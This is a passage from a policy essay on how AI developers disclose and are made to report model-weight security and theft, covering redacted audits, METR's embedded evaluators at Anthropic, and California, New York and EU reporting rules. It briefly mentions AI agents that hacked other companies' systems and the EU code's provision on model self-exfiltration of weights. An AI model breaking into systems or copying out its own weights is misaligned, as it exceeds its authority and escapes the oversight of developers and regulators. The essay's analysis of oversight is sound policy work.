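| Confidential audit | The auditor, and perhaps large customers | A certificate or a short opinion | The company usually chooses the auditor and the scope |
| Performance test with a summary | The testers and the security team | The attackers imitated, the time they had and the result | Failure by a weak team proves little |
| Unredacted report | A board, staff or government officials | A version with passages removed | The readers may be unable or unwilling to object |
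| Embedded evaluators | A small outside team | Findings, with some redactions | Few people, with limits on what they can see |

The Gladstone report is a good example of a useful redaction. It describes an attack that might cost as little as $20,000 and could shut down a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year, but it leaves out how the attack would work. This gives voters and investors the information they need about cost and damage without helping an attacker. The attack was sabotage rather than theft, but a report on weight theft could be redacted in the same way. According to its authors, an unredacted version circulated in the Trump White House, where officials could compare it with classified intelligence. The White House did not respond to TIME, so outsiders don't know what officials thought of it.

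That report also describes, citing national security officials and data-centre operators, one case in which attackers stole intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data centre. Because of redaction or the sources' caution, it doesn't identify the company or specify whether the stolen property included weights, so readers can't tell whether to count the case as a weight theft.

A performance test is probably the easiest to summarise safely. A developer could announce that in May a team of ten, with three months and a budget of $1 million, tried to copy the weights from the training servers, starting from an ordinary engineer's account. These are roughly the resources of RAND's third class of attacker. The developer would then report whether the team got the weights and how many of its attempts the security staff noticed. A thief could not learn from this where to start.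 If the team succeeded, the developer could fix the flaw before publishing, as software companies commonly do when someone reports one. The developer should set the publication date in advance, because it could otherwise use the repair as a reason never to publish.

Giving the full report to a company's board or staff protects the details but depends on people who answer to the company or share its interests. Government officials are more independent and know more about the attackers, but they may also have their own reasons to keep quiet, for example if the government uses the company's models.

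The main worry about auditors is who picks them. A company that can choose freely will be tempted to hire the most lenient firm, which gives auditors who want more work a reason to be lenient. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed a system to prevent this by rating evaluators and assigning them to companies. Until such a system exists, a published audit opinion should state who chose the auditor and what the auditor was and wasn't allowed to examine.

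Arnold objects to relying on disclosure at all. He has written at length about the harm done by excessive government secrecy, but he argues that publishing plans and test results won't protect a company from Chinese intelligence. Secure data centres and supply chains take years to build. He is right that an honest report on an insecure data centre doesn't make it secure. But a government that wanted to require more secure ones, as Arnold does, would still need to find out whether companies had built them, and would face the same choice among auditors, tests and inspectors.

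### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic went further than a one-off audit by giving six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR had already reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can say publicly that a redaction was unjustified, without revealing the redacted material.

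The right to complain is the most useful part of the arrangement. An outsider who had read the hidden caveats about weight security in Anthropic's August Risk Report could say whether they were minor or worrying without helping anyone steal the weights.

Reuters reported that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open. METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about the limits on access. Anthropic gives other evaluators less, and those in the lowest of its three tiers carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. A favourable review from that tier is weaker evidence because readers can't know whether an unfavourable one would have been published.

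Giving evaluators internal access creates a risk to weight security, because each evaluator is another potential insider with another laptop for a spy to attack. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, from Clubic, explains that Anthropic keeps its models' architecture from METR because evaluators may also work for other companies. The METR team works under binding agreements, and even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see its work. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that the evaluators see somewhat less than Anthropic's staff do. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz is glad that Anthropic and OpenAI, which made a similar promise, are letting evaluators in, but he complains that neither has delivered the full employee-like access it first offered.

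Security specialists disagreed about how much six people can do. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the move the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs replied, in effect, that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of practice. He expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unreviewed.

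Krell's objection is strong against a review of everything Anthropic does, but weaker against a review of one well-chosen question. In a few weeks, six people could find out how many accounts have standing access to the weights, or read the results of last year's break-in tests. They would probably need specialists' help to run a break-in test themselves, since METR's expertise is in evaluating models.

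No outside reviewer seems to have examined a developer's weight security and published a verdict. The closest reviews all cover something else. METR's published review of the February Risk Report dealt with automated research. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's planned work with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, concerns tests of its models. NCC Group published a report on Amazon's Nitro system, but that is one supplier's technology, and the report does not establish how Anthropic uses it. The assessments behind the Financial Times report may be what outsiders need, but they are unpublished. METR's agreement covers Anthropic's practices as well as its models, so it appears to let METR report on weight security if it chooses to.

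## What laws require developers to report

METR can look inside Anthropic's systems because Anthropic invited it. Developers that don't invite anyone still have to report to the authorities in California and the European Union, and from 1 January 2027 in New York too. These laws require developers to describe how they protect their weights, but they are less useful for finding out whether the protection worked. In California, a developer that discovers a theft usually doesn't have to report it unless somebody has died or been hurt.

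### Published plans

California's Senate Bill 53 (2025), or SB 53, covers any "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer counts as large, and has extra duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against insiders and outsiders. They must review the framework every year and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

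SB 53 sets no minimum for these practices, so a developer could comply by accurately describing weak ones. Developers also don't have to specify which attackers they can stop. But California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes materially misleading statements about following it. A complaint like the one Habryka made on a web forum about Anthropic's data centres could end up in court if it concerned a framework published under SB 53.

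The law gives developers an incentive to be vague, because a developer that promises to stop organised criminals takes a legal risk that one promising "appropriate protections" mostly avoids. The effect is probably modest, since a $1 million penalty matters little to a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act borrows much of this. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. The resulting amendment became law on 27 March 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments*). The two laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York exempts academic institutions and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the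 state. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must adequately protect such a model and its physical infrastructure, and must report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details, and developers can sign it as one way to show that they comply. The Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed. Signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and of their reports on each model, but only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may also remove anything that would weaken security or reveal sensitive commercial information.

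### How the EU code handles attackers

Under the code, a developer must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its protections are meant to stop. Of the three sets of rules, only the code clearly requires this kind of attacker scope. The goal must cover at least insiders and non-state outsiders.

The code describes the outsiders as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have their own attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. Apart from the currency, this description closely matches the crime syndicate in RAND's third class of attacker. The insiders are people or AI models with access to sensitive resources, such as senior managers, senior researchers and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company.

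A developer therefore can't leave out engineers who have access to the weights, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its ASL-3 standard. A developer could sign the code and still publish a narrower scope elsewhere, and outsiders might then see only one of the two scopes.

It is less clear whether the goal must cover states. It must also include "other expected threat actors", taking into account how capable the model is. Taken literally, this means that a developer that expects Chinese intelligence to attempt theft must aim to prevent it, although Anthropic says that no leading developer can. This gives developers a reason to underestimate who will attack them.

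The code then lists protections for meeting the goal, and a developer may replace most of them with others that achieve the same objectives. Signatories keep a register of every place where they store unreleased weights, and set up alerts for when weights are copied to devices they don't manage. They review who has access at least every six months, limit how fast data can leave, check the backgrounds of staff who could reach the weights, and periodically test employees' integrity. The code calls for outside security reviews only if the developer's own expertise is inadequate, and the developer largely judges that itself.

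When a developer puts a model on the market, it must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report, without redactions except those that national security law requires. The report must state the Security Goal, list all the protections, and explain how they meet the goal. It must also say how far the protections align with international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's 2024 study, which the code gives as an example. The code's description of outsiders also draws on RAND's scale. But a developer doesn't have to state a RAND level, and could compare its protections with a less demanding standard.

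Two limits affect what the AI Office learns. Developers owe it a Model Report only when they put a model on the market, so the office may have no report on a more capable model that a developer is still using internally. The security commitment also doesn't apply to models less capable than one anybody can download. This exemption is mostly sensible, since a thief would do better to download the stronger model, but a model that is weaker overall might still be better at something dangerous.

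### When a theft counts

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". One kind is "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" that "results in death or bodily injury". Exfiltration means getting data out, so this covers theft, but only if the theft kills or injures someone. A theft might also count if it led to a catastrophe, which the law defines as harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

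A wider definition in the same law includes thefts that cause "damage to, or loss of, property". It appears only in the whistleblower section, where it helps determine which employees are protected, and doesn't change what the company must report. But a protected employee could warn the attorney general about a theft the company had not disclosed, if the employee had reasonable cause to believe the theft created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

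The first version of New York's RAISE Act was stricter. It would have required developers to report unauthorised access to the weights (Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*), or their compromise or release, if this gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm (JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*), even when nobody had been hurt. The amended definition of a reportable incident, as given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), opens with the same words as California's. Legislators amended the Act to match California's law, so it most likely has the same injury condition.

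The EU code has no such condition. Signatories must report a "serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights", and the code defines exfiltration as "access or transfer" from secure storage by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. They would therefore have to report a breach in which an intruder opened the files but copied nothing.

Two weaknesses in the wording could help a developer avoid reporting a theft. The duty applies when the "involvement of their model" led to the breach, and a developer could argue that a stolen model is the object of a breach rather than a cause. This argument is weak, because the code's mention of unauthorised actors would then serve little purpose. The more serious weakness is that where the AI Act defines a term, its definition prevails over the code's. The Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly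 leads to" certain harms, including death, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property, as quoted in draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). A developer could argue that a theft with no visible consequences doesn't meet this definition, even though it is reportable under the code. The draft guidance doesn't settle the matter because it doesn't cover general-purpose models.

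In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the US government adopt a rule without the injury condition. Its *Advanced AI Framework* counts any "unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights" as a critical safety incident. Anthropic would be subject to this rule, so it was asking for a stricter duty than it has in California. But the proposal leaves out unauthorised access, which California's law includes, so if an intruder reached the weights but failed to copy them, that would not count as a critical safety incident.

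| Rule | Does a theft count without injury? | Does unauthorised access count? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, short of a catastrophe | Only if it leads to injury |
| RAISE Act, first version | Yes, if it shows increased risk | Yes, if it shows increased risk |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Probably not | Probably only if it leads to injury |
| EU code | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's proposal | Yes | No |

California's condition is defensible because "unauthorized access" is broad enough to include an engineer who opens the wrong folder, and an office that received a report of every such mistake might overlook serious incidents. But legislators could have excluded harmless access, as Anthropic did, without also excluding theft.

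None of these rules sets a deadline for reporting a failed attempt. Under the EU code, an attempt that could have become a serious incident is a "near miss". Developers include patterns of near misses in their reports on serious incidents, and may have to update a Model Report after a near miss.

### A theft discovered after eight months

Suppose a thief copies a developer's weights on 1 February 2027. The developer notices nothing until 1 October, when an engineer working on another problem finds the transfer in old logs. The stolen copy has caused no known harm. The developer is large, operates in New York and has signed the EU code.

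| Rule | Must it report? | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | None | Nobody |
| RAISE Act | Probably not | 4 October, if the theft counts | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| EU code | Yes | 6 October | The EU's AI Office |
| Anthropic's proposal | Yes | 16 October | A US agency |

SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovery to report an incident that counts, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The EU code allows five days, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report.

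These differences matter little when detection takes months. The theft went unnoticed for 242 days, so under a 15-day deadline the authorities would hear of it up to 257 days after it happened. A three-day deadline would cut that by 12 days, or less than 5 percent. Faster detection would save far more time, but none of the deadlines requires it.

California's injury condition also delays the report until a warning is least useful. Suppose a model is stolen in October and helps someone hurt people in December. The developer must report the theft only after it discovers the connection to the injuries. It may never discover this, because it has no logs of what the thief does with the model on private servers. If the developer had reported the theft in October, an intelligence agency could have started looking for the copy then.

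The reports also differ in content. A California report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of the incident and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York requires the same four things, according to IRMI. A report under the EU code must give the incident's start and end dates and the chain of events, with a fuller analysis of the causes to follow. The AI Office could use the start date to work out how long a theft went unnoticed, which is a useful measure of how well the developer detects theft.

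The public might not learn of the theft under any of these rules. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and Anthropic proposes the same exemption. The European Commission says developers file EU reports through a confidential platform. A developer could say nothing publicly about the theft, but if it told Californians after 1 October that it knew of none, it would probably be breaking SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

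### What regulators have done so far

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, examine models, require corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The European Commission sent its first formal requests within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some asked about safety and security, including how developers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, which seems broad enough to include weight theft. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology,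 said those requests went to about ten companies with the most advanced models. She also confirmed that the Commission had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*).

The Commission's best-known inquiries concern models that broke into other companies' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic told it about those incidents before announcing them, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This suggests that developers notify the Commission of some serious failures, though both incidents were about to become public anyway. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. By late November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they affected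 the EU and how the companies had since changed their security practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The answers could reveal more about progress than anything either company has published, but outsiders would benefit only if the Commission released them or a summary.

California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of incident reports every year from January 2027. If a summary lists no weight thefts, that will mean only that no developer reported one that had killed or injured anyone. Thefts may still have taken place, including some that developers knew about.

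### Requests from Washington

Federal officials have relied mostly on requests, contracts and voluntary commitments. On 30 September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to AI companies asking for data on attempted thefts of their weights and on their defences. His request covered failed attempts, which the state laws and the EU code don't require companies to report by any deadline.

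Answers would be hard to compare unless companies defined an attempt the same way. A company that counts every suspicious email might report 40,000 attempts in a year, while one that counts only intruders who got into its network might report three. The second company could easily be less secure. Better monitoring would also raise either figure. It would help to ask how far each attempt got and how long the company took to notice it.

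A letter from a member of the minority party also has no legal force. But Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, as Uuk notes, so from January they will control the committees, which can issue subpoenas.

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it uses, covering theft among other risks. Such requirements apply through military contracts, so they don't bind developers that sell nothing to the military. RAND's list of controls and NIST's work on AI security are public, but a company can use them without publishing which controls it lacks.

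A bill introduced by Senators Schatz and Warner on 24 September would go further by creating a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the bill would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Penalties for a single continuing violation could therefore exceed California's $1 million maximum on the fifth day.

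### Whether to require a common level

Under these laws, developers publish plans for outsiders to read and report some incidents to authorities. The plans and reports don't provide a figure showing whether one developer protects its weights better than another, or better than it did a year ago. A legislature could change this by requiring every large developer to reach a stated security level, such as RAND's SL3, before it trains a model above a certain capability.

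A required level of security would remove the reward for vague promises. It would also ease the competitive disadvantage Nevo described, because every large developer would have to pay for the same protection. It would protect the public too, which has no say in a company's security budget.

The main difficulty is choosing which security level to require. Nobody knows how to combine SL5 protection with a large public service. If a law required SL3, companies could advertise that they met the legal standard while remaining open to theft by states. RAND also rewrote its SL3 list within about two years, and legislatures rarely work that fast. RAND didn't intend its benchmarks as a compliance regime.

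A legislature could instead require developers to report against a common scale without requiring them to reach a particular level. The EU is already close to this, because the AI Office receives Security Goals and lists of protections from the developers that signed the code. The office could publish totals without naming developers, such as how many have goals that include protecting against states and how many had an outside team try to steal their weights in the past year. Annual totals would give the public a rough measure of the industry's progress while revealing very little to thieves.

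### Whether to require an audit

Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and a number of researchers complained in an open letter, described by Uuk, that the EU's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. New York's legislators considered requiring third-party audits, but the final Act leaves them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them, but it doesn't require an audit of their security.

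Anthropic wrote in its June proposal that "self-assessment is not enough". The proposal would require independent evaluators to review developers' risk reports, and would require developers to run regular penetration tests that cover weights and insiders. But the evaluators would only have to assess four dangers (biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research), so a review could meet the requirement without examining weight security closely. Developers would have to tell the government what categories of problems the penetration tests found and how far repairs have progressed, but not whether the testers reached the weights.

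Opponents of mandatory audits can point to the lack of an agreed protocol, and Anthropic accepts that a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't exist yet. Auditors also add to insider risk, and a lenient audit may be worse than none if it leads a board to stop spending on security.

These are good reasons to start with narrow audits. Even without elite testers, an auditor can determine whether the company has a register of copies of the weights that matches what is on its servers, and whether last year's penetration test took place and had the result the company reported. Auditors have done this kind of work in other industries for decades, and a law could require it now.
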